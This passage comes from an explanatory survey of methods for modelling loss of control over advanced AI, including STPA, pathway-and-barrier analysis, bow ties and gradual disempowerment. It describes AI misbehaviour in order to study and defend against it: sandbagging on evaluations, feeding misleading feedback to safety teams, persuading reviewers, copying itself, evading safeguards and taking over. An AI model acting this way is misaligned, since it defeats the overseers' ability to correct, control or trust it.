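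Murray and colleagues believe that their method would also work for loss of control, because loss of control also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. This seems reasonable for a single AI agent that breaks into a company's servers, but nearly every part of the calculation would have to change for superintelligence.

Criminals attacked computers long before they had AI, so analysts can estimate a baseline risk of cyberattacks without AI and then add the uplift from AI. Loss of control can't happen without AI, so analysts would have to estimate that entire risk directly, without historical rates to start from.

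Counting human attackers would make little sense as a way to estimate the number of attempts, and counting AI systems could be misleading because copies of a model may not act independently. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, each with a 0.1% chance of trying to escape human control. If the copies are independent, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. If they share the same hidden goal and all behave alike, the chance is only 0.1%, but all 1,000 would try together. Copies of one model have the same training, so the truth may be closer to the second case, in which attempts are rarer but much harder to stop.

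Analysts of cyberattacks can take their list of steps from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, but Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent exists for loss of control. A superintelligent system might also use methods that no person would think of. A Bayesian network can allow for this with a *leak* term, the probability that something happens through a route the model leaves out. If the listed routes have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and the leak is 5%, the total is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they have not included every route. For superintelligence, the leak might be the most important number in the model, but it is as hard to estimate as the "other" boxes in ASI-PATH.

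**The choice of scenarios.** The nine cyberattack scenarios lean towards kinds of attack that have been common. Murray and colleagues defend this by arguing that entirely new kinds, such as an AI agent attacking a new type of target, would probably make up little of the risk over the next 12 months. In 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. One incident does not prove that such attacks are a large share of the total, but it suggests that past cases can quickly become a poor guide.

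**The indicators.** A benchmark cannot measure abilities beyond its hardest tasks. More seriously, an AI might deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Suppose test results imply a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that the system is hiding abilities that would make the risk 20%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, which is over 20 times what the tests imply. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of underestimated abilities would outweigh every other parameter if analysts included it, because it would affect all their risk models.

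Expected damage in dollars is a poor measure of an outcome that nobody can repair. The simulations represent uncertainty about the average loss, not the full spread of losses, so Murray and colleagues warn that the simulations probably underestimate risks dominated by a few enormous events. *Dark Speculation* uses a process that requires a finite average loss and allows catastrophes to happen repeatedly, but humanity can go extinct only once. For extinction, the useful result would be the probability that it happens within *t* years, which is 1 − e<sup>−λ*t*</sup> if the rate λ stays constant. A rate of 0.1% a year gives about 9.5% over a century. But the rate would probably change, because a system that wanted to take control would have reason to wait until it was strong enough to succeed.

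People would react to a dangerous system by adding safeguards, and the system would react to the safeguards. A network with separate nodes for each month could represent these reactions, but analysts would have to estimate how a system far more capable than they are would respond to each new safeguard.

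## Analysing the system of control with STPA

Even an accurate estimate of a risk may not show how to reduce it. Suppose two AI developers each stop 45% of the dangerous incidents their systems cause. The first notices 50% of incidents in time and stops 90% of those. The second notices 90% in time but stops only 50% of those. The first developer needs better monitoring, while the second needs a stronger response. If the first perfected its response instead, it would still stop only half of its incidents.

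Process-level analysis means studying how a catastrophe would unfold and which decisions, controls and feedback would allow it, instead of judging only the final outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends that people compare the pathways they have in mind before comparing their estimates of the probability of extinction. It also argues that researchers can't run an experiment on extinction, but they can measure how often staff detect a given dangerous behaviour in time and how often they then stop it. Results from today's systems may not hold for more capable ones, but they replace some of the guesswork.

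This kind of analysis has several names. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls it a "pathway-and-barrier approach". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls it "risk pathway modeling" and traces six kinds of catastrophe, including sudden and gradual loss of control, from the first hazard to the final harm. It argues that mapping the steps helps people find measures suited to each scenario. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) uses "process-oriented hazard analysis" for a version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) adapted to AI. STPA is the most fully developed method of this kind, and engineers already use it in aviation, rail, car-making and defence.

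### Accidents without broken parts

A driver who wrongly believes the car is in reverse may press the accelerator and hit the wall in front, even though the pedal, gearbox and engine all work. An engineer looking only for broken parts would find nothing to repair, but a clearer display of the selected gear might have prevented the crash.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a theory that covers such cases. Her System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) treats accidents as failures of control, whether or not any part breaks. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists its three basic concepts:

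- **Constraints** are the limits within which a system must stay to be safe. For example, a car must not move towards an obstacle.
- **Hierarchical levels of control** are layers in which each level limits what the one below may do. A government regulates a company, its managers direct the engineers, and the engineers operate a machine.
- **Process models** are controllers' beliefs about whatever they control. The driver's process model was wrong about the gear.

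In STPA, safety is a property of the whole system, and engineers can't calculate it from the reliability of the parts. An AI company might have monitoring software that flags every dangerous action and a shutdown command that always works, but it can still lose control of its AI if a committee takes two days to approve the shutdown.

Controls also tend to weaken over time. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reports Leveson's observation that organisations become complacent when nothing goes wrong, and that people's beliefs about a system become outdated as it changes. Several weaknesses can build up before one event exposes them all in an accident, and investigators who address only that event leave the weaknesses in place.

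### Four steps and one example

STPA uses this theory to look for possible accidents in advance. Suppose a developer has released an AI model and has to keep its safeguards strong enough for what the model can do. The developer learns about the model's abilities from tests called evaluations. The hazard in this example comes from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), but the dates and figures are invented.

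Analysts first choose the *losses* they want to prevent, which are outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable. Here, the loss is that people can no longer correct or stop the model. Analysts then identify *hazards*, which are system states that would lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. The hazard here is that the safeguards do not match the model's abilities or autonomy. A hazard does not always lead to a loss, just as a car with worn brakes may never meet an obstacle. The first constraint rules out this hazard by requiring that the safeguards always match or exceed the model's actual abilities.

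In the second step, analysts draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what. Arrows pointing down show commands, and arrows pointing up show feedback. The main loop in the example runs as follows:

1. The developer's safety team, which is the controller, chooses the safeguards. It can limit the model's permissions, add monitoring or take the model offline.
2. The safeguards restrict the deployed model, which is the controlled process.
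3. Evaluators test the model and send the results to the safety team as feedback.
4. The team updates its process model, which is its belief about what the model can do. It then uses a decision rule, which engineers call a *control algorithm*, to choose the next safeguards.

Managers control the team by setting its budget and the model's release date, and governments control the managers by setting legal requirements. These controllers also act on beliefs and feedback that may be wrong.

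The third step is to find *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that lead to a hazard in certain circumstances. Analysts check each command for four kinds of error. The table shows this check for the safety team's command to change the safeguards.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | An update gives the model a dangerous ability, but the team leaves the safeguards unchanged |
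| The controller gives it when doing so creates a hazard | The team relaxes the safeguards after a test that understated the model's abilities |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The team strengthens the safeguards three weeks after the updated model goes into use |
| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The team adds extra monitoring for a month, then removes it although the model is as capable as before |

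In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) postpones asking why the team would make these mistakes and whether another safeguard would catch them. This makes it harder to dismiss a mistake just because it seems unlikely.

Finally, analysts work out *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe control action or hazard could occur. They look for four kinds of cause. The controller may make a bad decision despite accurate feedback, or a reasonable decision based on feedback that is wrong, late or missing. A correct command may fail to reach the controlled process, or the process may not respond to it as expected.

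The late change listed in the table could happen like this. In March, evaluators correctly report that the model can't break into secure computer networks. In April, engineers give it better tools, and now it can. The next evaluation is not due until June, so the team keeps relying on the March result and leaves the safeguards unchanged. The test was accurate and everybody followed the rules, but the result no longer applied once the model had the new tools. A fault tree might contain a single box for "inadequate safeguards", which would not show that the evaluation schedule was the problem.

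This scenario suggests the more specific constraint that engineers must not deploy any change to the model, its tools or its permissions until evaluators have tested the changed system and the team has approved its safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues also write constraints for when the first one fails. If the model's abilities exceed its safeguards, the developer must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to activities they already cover. If harm has already occurred, the developer must stop the model, audit what it did, repair the damage and keep the model offline until the safeguards have passed new checks.

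Analysts can also use the loop to find delays. Suppose evaluators test the model every 90 days and take 10 days to analyse the results, the team takes 14 days to decide, and engineers take 7 days to install new safeguards. An ability that appears just after a test could go without suitable safeguards for 90 + 10 + 14 + 7 = 121 days. Testing twice as often would cut this to 76 days, while halving the decision time would cut it only to 114. Testing every change before release would remove the delay for abilities that engineers add. These tests would not help if users found a dangerous new way to use an unchanged model, so the team would also need feedback from monitoring.

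*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the general problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control. The gap widens whenever AI's capabilities grow faster than people's ability to control them. But nobody has a common scale for measuring the two, and a widening gap can still be safe if the safeguards started with a large margin. The 121-day delay is only one part of that gap, but a developer can measure it and assign someone to shorten it.

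### How developers could lose control

Three studies have applied these ideas to advanced AI. Mylius considered an AI company whose researchers use an AI agent they can't fully trust, and looked for ways the agent could send the company's secret code to outsiders. Mylius began with a published sketch of a safety case for this situation and a list of 18 hazards, then traced four unsafe control actions to their possible causes.

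Barrett and colleagues worked at a more general level. They took a simple loop in which people control a system containing AI, and asked how features of advanced AI, such as its speed or capacity for deception, could defeat each part of the loop. They described 16 scenarios in detail.

Carlucci and colleagues studied a generic company that uses an AI agent to write its software, and reconstructed its controls from public documents. They identified six losses and eight hazards, and used a language model to help generate about 250 loss scenarios, which they reduced to 35 general types. They also used two related methods. *Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis* (STECA) is a way to look for gaps in a plan before examining the working system. The *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM) is a way to examine how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm when nothing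 has failed.

All three studies describe people who know they should intervene but do not do so in time. In one of Carlucci and colleagues' examples, a safety team stops an AI agent only after it has produced something harmful, because approval takes too long or the warning is stuck in a queue. Mylius describes a team that detects an attempted theft but lets the agent continue so that it can finish important research. The security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers, so better detection would not solve the problem.

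Barrett and colleagues extend this to whole industries and governments. If essential services come to depend on an AI system, the people in charge may be unwilling to switch it off even when they know they should. Governments may also relax safety rules because no accident has happened, but that is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of an accident is 10% a year, there is a 59% chance of five years without one.

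Six of the 16 scenarios involve a flawed process model, meaning that the controller has false beliefs about the system it controls. People may be wrong about an AI's goals. They may also underestimate its abilities, because new ones have appeared or because it hid them during tests, and would then choose safeguards suited to a weaker system. Overestimating an AI can also be dangerous, because people may rely on it for a task it can't perform.

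In another of Mylius' scenarios, an agent persuades a human reviewer to approve harmful work. This can happen only if the reviewer is open to persuasion and the agent can communicate with them. A company can't make its reviewers immune to persuasion, but it can limit their contact with the agent, rotate them or have someone else check their decisions. An analyst who recorded only "human error" could easily miss these remedies.

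Using STECA, Carlucci and colleagues found four important tasks in published safety documents that nobody was named to perform: keeping access policies up to date, assessing catastrophic risks, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. The documents named someone who could temporarily expand a model's use before a full audit, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. Companies may have assigned these tasks internally, but outsiders can't check.

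Controls on an AI agent can drift out of date. The same company policies usually govern the agent's permissions, the monitoring of its work and the review of its code. Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to show how pressure to work faster could gradually loosen all three at once. This common cause of failure develops over months, through decisions that each seem reasonable. A similar problem can arise overnight if the company switches to a new model while its monitoring is still set up for the old one.

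Another of their patterns is a feedback loop. An AI agent writes code, the company adds the code to its software, and the agent later reads that software as a guide to what is normal. The company may eventually judge the agent's work by standards the agent helped to write.

The studies identify possible problems that tests of an AI model alone would miss, such as a security team that lacks authority or a policy that nobody is responsible for updating. But Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of their hazards occur at a real company. Barrett and colleagues tried out their list on a fictional intelligence agency that uses AI to scan conversations for bomb threats. They found it easy to apply, but they had written the list themselves and did not compare it with other methods.

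Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss. This is plausible, but the safety-case sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it is weak evidence that STPA works better than other methods. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes, and proposes that companies try STPA and compare the results with those of their current methods. The comparison would be more convincing if separate teams analysed the same system without seeing each other's work.

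### Choosing what to fix first

STPA produces no probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson et al.) argues that qualitative analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use for setting priorities, defining limits on risk or comparing policies. For example, a company that could address only five of the 35 types of loss scenario would find it hard to use the analysis to choose which five.

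Carlucci and colleagues do not rank their results, because they think rankings based on public information would look more scientific than they are. Counting how many losses each hazard is connected to would not give a reliable ranking either. They connect inadequate safeguards to all six losses and the inability to shut a system down safely to only three, but being unable to shut down a dangerous AI could easily be worse.

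Mylius replies that expert judgement may be the best available guide when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. STPA also records which unsafe actions could lead to which hazards and losses, so analysts can start with the loss they most want to prevent and examine only the actions that could cause it. This lets them prioritise by severity, but not by likelihood.

Some decisions depend less on likelihoods than others. If a developer finds that nobody has the authority to pause its model, it can easily give someone that authority without first estimating the risk. But a government comparing the risks from AI and pandemics still needs probabilities.

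Analysts can partly combine the two approaches by using STPA to find the important steps and then measuring those they can. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that people inside a company could use its records of incidents, alerts and reviews to set priorities. For example, the records might show how many warnings staff answered in time. This would help the two developers who each stop 45% of incidents, but it would not give either of them the probability of an existential catastrophe.

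### What the diagram leaves out

Different analysts can draw different diagrams of the same system. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) says STPA is widely acknowledged to be difficult, and attributes its subjectivity to analysts' limited knowledge and judgement. *From Silos to Systems* warns that analysts can choose to omit people and institutions as well as include them.

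Two existing studies of AI agents working inside AI companies differ widely in how much they include. Mylius' list of the people, teams and systems involved has 14 entries, while the STPA diagram by Carlucci and colleagues has three controllers and the company's software. The studies had different purposes, and Carlucci and colleagues deliberately kept theirs simple, but these choices affect the findings. If the diagram for the evaluation example left out the managers who set release dates, the analysts might recommend more frequent tests and never notice that the managers could ignore the test results.

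Carlucci and colleagues draw the system's outer boundary around the company, so their most relevant loss is that people lose control of its software or computer systems. They treat loss of life, or of human control over the planet, as a loss for society, a separate and higher level of the system. Barrett and colleagues don't fully address systems that improve themselves, groups of interacting AI agents or situations with no single controller. All three could be important for superintelligence, especially if several companies and governments are competing to build it. The governments at the top of the diagram might not agree on the constraints.

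As with fault trees, comparing lists from separate analysts can reveal omissions, and *From Silos to Systems* suggests choosing analysts with different backgrounds. Language models can reduce the work involved, and Mylius argues that they can help more easily with STPA than with an open-ended discussion because STPA divides the analysis into small, well-defined tasks. However, Carlucci and colleagues warn that using a language model can skew which scenarios people consider. Generating more scenarios would also not help much if they all came from a diagram with the same omission.

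Carlucci and colleagues' better defence of STPA is that it makes judgements visible, even though it doesn't eliminate them. For example, anyone who notices that a diagram leaves out a regulator can object.

Critics also worry that the method takes too much time and expertise. Mylius responds by citing a trial at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of the company's services. Finding the defects they identified earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This suggests that a small team can produce useful results, but keeping an online service running is a much more familiar problem than controlling a superintelligent AI.

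### When the AI understands its controllers

Unlike reactors and the other machines that safety engineers usually study, an advanced AI might have a model of the safety team, including what the team tests for and how it reacts to the results. Barrett and colleagues mention the possibility of *control inversion*, in which the AI ends up controlling the people who are supposed to control it.

This would undermine the loop in the evaluation example. The first constraint requires safeguards that match the model's actual abilities, but the team knows those abilities only through tests. If the model sandbags, it partly controls the feedback the team receives. Testing twice as often would solve much of the problem of outdated results, but if the model hides its abilities, the extra tests might only give the team more false reassurance.

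Analysts can include deception in STPA. Carlucci and colleagues list deliberately misleading feedback among their types of loss scenario, and Barrett and colleagues describe an AI that behaves well during tests so that it can pursue other goals later. But analysts who identify deception as a possible cause still do not know what form it will take. Like risk modellers, they would also have to repeat the analysis after adding each safeguard, in case the AI adapted to it.

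FRAM has a more basic problem with strategic systems. It assumes that variations in behaviour come from people and machines doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an AI trying to evade its controls would violate this assumption, and they limit their FRAM findings to cases that don't require such intent.

Barrett and colleagues defend the use of STPA for highly capable AI by comparing such AI to a large organisation. A chief executive can direct thousands of employees who together know and can do far more than any one person. Employees also understand their bosses and sometimes deceive them, yet analysts have applied STPA to such organisations.

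Barrett and colleagues concede that an AI might differ greatly from people in speed, in how hard it pursues its goals and in how widely it can deceive. Employees also have different interests from one another, and many would report a colleague who was planning something terrible, whereas copies of one AI model might share a goal and have no reason to report each other. The comparison shows that less capable controllers can sometimes direct a more capable group, but an organisation of people is probably much easier to control than a superintelligence.

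Another objection is that drawing a control structure makes no sense for a system that nobody can control. Barrett and colleagues answer that trying to draw one could help designers discover this before they build the system. They say it is an open question whether their framework can be applied to superintelligence at all, and that there can't yet be any evidence that it works.

In the evaluation example, analysts who suspected deception would look for feedback that the model could not influence. If they found none, they could look for safeguards that would work however capable the model was, such as denying it access to anything it could use to cause serious harm. If such safeguards were impossible or made the model useless, the developer would have a specific reason not to deploy it, even without agreement on the probability of catastrophe.

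## Following the pathway from first failure to permanent loss

In STPA, analysts start with the people and systems meant to control an AI and examine how each could act unsafely. In another form of process-level analysis, they start with a first failure and trace its effects through power grids, markets and governments. Barrett and colleagues, who used STPA, point to the questions analysts must answer in this wider analysis: how losing control of an AI could affect critical systems, how the damage would spread, and why attempts to prevent or limit it would fail.

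### Seven stages, each with its own evidence

Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki set out such a sequence in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026. It has seven stages, with *barriers* between them, meaning anything that could stop the sequence or limit its consequences. The table applies the stages to an invented case in which several countries use the same AI to run their power grids.

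| Stage | What happens in the invented case | What an analyst would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | After an update, the AI misjudges demand in a heatwave | Tests can miss the fault |
| Real-world effects | It cuts off several large cities | It can act without an engineer's approval |
| Spread | Water pumps, phone networks and hospitals stop working | Their backup power runs out before the grid returns |
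| Failed intervention | Engineers cannot run the grid by hand | Too few people still have the skills |
| Catastrophe | Shortages of water, food and medicine kill millions | The blackout outlasts emergency supplies and outside help |
| Failed recovery | The survivors cannot rebuild | They have lost the necessary knowledge, tools or cooperation |
| Permanent outcome | Civilisation never returns, or everyone dies | No later generation could rebuild, or something kills every remaining group |

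The stages may overlap, and some catastrophes would skip several of them. But evidence for one stage is not evidence for the next. A laboratory test might prove that the AI misjudges demand without showing whether hospitals have enough fuel for their generators. Sienicki and Sienicki give a real example of this limit. In 2010, Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues showed mathematically that failures can cascade between networks that depend on each other, and that the linked networks can be more fragile than each would be alone. This supports the claim that failures can spread, but to apply it to a particular country, an analyst would need to know how its networks depend on each other and what backups they have. Even then, a cascade would not amount to extinction.

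Separating the stages also helps analysts choose remedies. Two failures of the phone network, for example, might look identical from outside but need different fixes. If the network fails because it has no electricity, larger batteries would help. If it fails because it runs on the same faulty AI as the grid, batteries would be useless, and the phone company would need a different system.

Later stages can also make earlier ones worse. Without phones, repair crews cannot coordinate, so the blackout lasts longer and more phone masts lose power. The ability to organise a response may therefore matter as much as the equipment, because a country might still have engineers, fuel and spare parts but be unable to bring them together.

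### From catastrophe to permanent loss

The last two rows of the table have the least evidence, although they need the most. Most of humanity would survive a blackout that killed millions, so an analyst who argues that it could lead to extinction has to explain what would kill the survivors, including people who never depended on the grid. RAND's team had the same difficulty with isolated communities. For unrecoverable collapse, the analyst has to explain what would stop the survivors and all their descendants from rebuilding, since fifty years without recovery would not prove that recovery was impossible.

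Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that its effects are permanent:

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*)

Here *E* is an existential catastrophe, *C* is a civilisation-scale disaster involving AI, and *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids every existential outcome if that disaster happens. The last term covers existential catastrophes that occur without such a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any of these numbers, but suppose P(*C*) is 10%, *Q* is 95% and the last term is 2%. P(*E*) is then 10% × 5% + 2% = 2.5%, so an analyst who studied only such disasters would miss four fifths of the risk.

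*Q* is hard to estimate partly because humanity has to avoid all three of extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent disempowerment. If each has a 10% chance of following the disaster, *Q* could be anywhere from 70%, if no two of them ever occur together, to 90%, if all three always do.

*Q* can also mislead people who use it to judge a policy, because it can fall even when the policy reduces the risk of permanent loss. Suppose a milder disaster has an 8% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 1% chance of becoming permanent. A severe disaster has a 2% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 50% chance of becoming permanent. The risk of permanent loss is 0.08% + 1% = 1.08%, and *Q* is about 89%. A policy that prevented the milder disaster would reduce the risk to 1%, but *Q* would fall to 50% because only the severe disaster could still happen.

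Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the route to extinction into three phases. A catastrophe has to start, reach a global scale and then reach everyone. Prevention works against the first phase, response against the second and resilience against the third. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of getting past prevention, 20% past response and 5% past resilience, the chance of extinction is 0.1%. Halving any of the three chances halves the total, as the Effective Altruism Forum's article on the idea explains. A cut of one percentage point reduces the total more where the chance is already small. Going from 5% to 4% removes a fifth of the total risk, while going from 10% to 9% removes a tenth.

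This is a good argument for not spending everything on prevention, but nobody knows whether halving the last figure would be cheaper than halving the first. The calculation also assumes that strengthening one defence leaves the other two unchanged. But response and recovery may depend on the same hospitals, communications and governments, so one failure could weaken both. Resilience against extinction might also do nothing to prevent permanent disempowerment.

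### When there is no first failure

A sequence of events can lead to permanent disempowerment without any accident. In Sienicki and Sienicki's version, people hand important decisions to AI, their influence over society weakens, and they lose every realistic way of getting it back. Each decision to delegate might be sensible. For example, a hospital may let AI allocate beds, and a ministry may let it draft budgets, because it does the work better than their staff.

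Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why many such decisions could add up to a catastrophe. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and workers receive about 60% of its income. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI did nearly all the work, companies would have less reason to pay people, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

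At first, people might keep their wealth while their share of economic power shrank, and this stage would look like prosperity. Later, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they struggled to meet basic needs. This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could notice this process and still fail to stop it, because companies profiting from AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more workers and earn more money. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account, like Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating disruptions, includes only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or influence may organise, strike, vote for bans or refuse to use AI, and different countries may take different paths. Jedlička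 also expects people to react to what they think AI will do, much as customers who believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Major conflict could therefore begin before AI has taken over much work.

Jedlička is right that a pathway needs arrows for opposition as well as for momentum, but the objection does not show that opposition would succeed. Workers have usually had power because others needed their labour, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose this source of power. Success seems to depend mainly on timing, since resistance has much better prospects if it starts while most people still have jobs.

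For this sequence, the amount of work that AI does is weak evidence of danger, because people delegate to machines and institutions all the time and can often reverse the decision. An analyst would need to check whether they could still do so in practice. A hospital might have the legal right to switch off its AI but no staff who remember how to allocate beds without it. Regular exercises in working without AI would reveal such a problem while there was still time to train people.

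### The gap between capability and control

The gap between what AI can do and what people can control matters in both the sudden and the gradual sequence. Sienicki and Sienicki call it the *capability-control gap* and write it as:

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

*C*<sub>AI</sub> stands for what AI systems can do at time *t* that could have serious consequences. *C*<sub>control</sub> stands for the ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, restrict and stop AI systems. *Q* covers recovery after a disaster, so *C*<sub>control</sub> does not include it.

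Neither quantity in the formula has an agreed measure, so even the direction in which the gap changes depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose capability rises from 50 to 60 points and control from 40 to 48. The gap grows from 10 to 12. On a scale that makes every control score one and a half times as high, control rises from 60 to 72 and the gap goes from −10 to −12, so control appears to be pulling further ahead.

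Even if everyone agreed on the scale, a single score for control could also hide a critical weakness. To stop a dangerous AI process, people have to notice it, find all the systems involved, have the authority to act, be able to disconnect those systems, and keep essential services running meanwhile. An organisation that scored ten out of ten on four of these and zero on the fifth would average eight, but it might be unable to stop anything. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend assessing each way of failing separately and treat the formula as shorthand for a question. This is sensible, but it means that anyone who says the gap is widening still has to specify which ability has outgrown which safeguard.

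### Bow tie analysis

Safety engineers have a simple way to draw the barriers on a pathway. A *bow tie* diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. It is in effect a fault tree joined to an event tree. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, describe how to build one:

1. Choose the central event.
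2. List what could cause it.
3. Between each cause and the event, add *preventive* barriers, which could stop the event from happening.
4. List what could follow from the event.
5. Between the event and each consequence, add *reactive* barriers, which could limit the harm.

More detailed versions also include conditions that could weaken a barrier, and ways to protect against them. Koessler and Schuett apply the method to an AI model that copies itself during or just after training.

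| Part of the diagram | Example |
|---|---|
| Causes | The model has access to extra hardware, or persuades someone to provide it |
| Preventive barriers | Isolation from outside networks, and approval by several people before anyone grants access |
| Central event | The model copies itself |
| Consequences | Nobody notices, or staff cannot tell whether they have found every copy |
| Reactive barriers | Access controls, automatic searches for copies, and a plan for responding |

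Access controls appear on both sides of the event. If the model copied itself by defeating them, they might not limit the damage afterwards either. The diagram makes the repetition easy to spot, but no line connects the two entries, so a reader who just counted barriers would overestimate the protection.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) puts a more serious event in the middle: people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. The causes include deception and rapid self-improvement, and the preventive barriers include adversarial testing, limits on computing power and tools for inspecting the model's internal workings. On the right, the agent pursues its own goals and gains resources, causing a global catastrophe. The reactive barriers are an internationally coordinated shutdown, human oversight and a prepared emergency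 response.

Human oversight can still serve as a barrier after people lose effective control if "control" means one company's control of one agent, because other people could intervene. If nobody anywhere can stop the agent, nearly all the barriers on the right of the diagram disappear, and safety depends on those on the left. Analysts therefore need to define the central event precisely before they count the barriers after it.

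The bow tie method is quick and easy to explain. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) used it in interviews with people who build AI agents. Each developer put a risk they had tried to reduce in the middle of a bow tie diagram, then described their safeguards and the difficulties and trade-offs involved. Koessler and Schuett warn that such diagrams often only record what people already know. The method also assumes that causes lead to consequences in a straight line, so it is poorly suited to studying competition between AI companies, where each company's response changes what the others do.

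### Seven dimensions and two ways to lose control

Before drawing a pathway, analysts can classify the risk. Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses seven dimensions to do this. The table shows how Chin classifies sudden loss of control, in which an AI rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes over, and gradual loss of control.

| Dimension | What it describes | Sudden loss | Gradual loss |
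|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether anyone means to cause harm | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether the AI causes harm by succeeding or by failing | Succeeding | Variable |
| Entity | Whether people or AI systems cause the harm | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | Whether one agent or several are responsible | One | Several |
| Linearity | Whether events follow a direct chain or involve feedback and cascades | Direct chain | Feedback and cascades |
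| Reach | Whether the harm stays with those involved or spreads to others | Those involved | Those involved |
| Order | Whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier one | Direct | Variable |

Chin acknowledges that the classification is partly subjective. The summary at the end of the paper lists gradual loss as a risk from AI that succeeds and as a direct effect, instead of "variable" on both. The entries for reach are harder to defend, because harm from human extinction would extend beyond the people who built or used the AI.

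Linearity is the most useful of the seven because it helps analysts choose a method. Chin recommends traditional risk analysis for direct chains and STPA for risks that involve feedback. By that rule, bow-tie analysis might suit a single AI's takeover but would be a poor choice for gradual disempowerment.

Chin then draws a pathway for each risk from a hazard through an event to a consequence. In the sudden case, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is an attack using physical weapons, and the consequence is extinction. Most of the barriers come early, such as halting development when AI is close to automating a dangerous amount of AI research. In the gradual case, the hazard is AI that can do many kinds of work, the event is that it replaces human workers, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. Here the barriers mostly come late, because people want capable AI.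 Society has to manage how it uses AI and make sure people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

Chin compares each pathway to a historical event. The example for sudden loss is the 1973 coup in Chile, in which the armed forces secretly organised against an elected government and overthrew it. For gradual loss, it is the "flash crash" of May 2010. Stock markets had come to rely on automated trading over several years, and then a single large sale set off a chain of automatic selling that briefly wiped out almost $1 trillion.

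These comparisons are reasonable evidence for the early and middle stages of a pathway. A powerful group can hide its plans until it acts, and automation that spreads slowly can fail quickly. But the Chilean dictatorship ended after 17 years, and share prices recovered within half an hour. The comparisons therefore offer no support for the final step, permanent loss, which would make a catastrophe existential.

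### What the barriers leave out

The main benefit of mapping a pathway is that analysts can see where barriers are missing. In the power-grid case, they might find ten safeguards against a faulty update and none that would help engineers run the grid by hand.

Choosing between fixes is harder, because neither Chin nor Sienicki and Sienicki assign probabilities to the pathways they describe. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios can't support real decisions about trade-offs without estimates, and that estimates alone give an incomplete picture of the risk. If retraining engineers and installing a second control system each cost $1 billion, the diagram alone will not show which would save more lives.

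A harmful sequence may also bypass a barrier. Better alignment would do little against a criminal whose AI already follows instructions. Cutting an AI off from the internet doesn't stop people from acting on its advice, and switching it off would not end a blackout it had already started. Suppose the routes on a diagram have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the routes missing from it have a 2% chance. If the two kinds of catastrophe never occur together, barriers that stop 90% of the first kind and none of the second reduce the total chance only from 3% to 2.1%.

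The reduction could be smaller still against an AI that chooses its route. If developers block two of three open routes, a capable system will take the third. Blocking the two would then barely reduce the risk, although the diagram would look much safer.

### A path that nobody can describe

Some people conclude that tracing this pathway is pointless for superintelligence. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will decide the game. Likewise, people might be right to expect defeat by a far more intelligent AI even if they could not describe how it would win. Chin observes that arguments for a sudden takeover rarely spell out a physical path. They rely instead on the general claims that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal and that it would seek power as a means to achieve it. Catastrophe is supposed to follow by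 default from these two claims.

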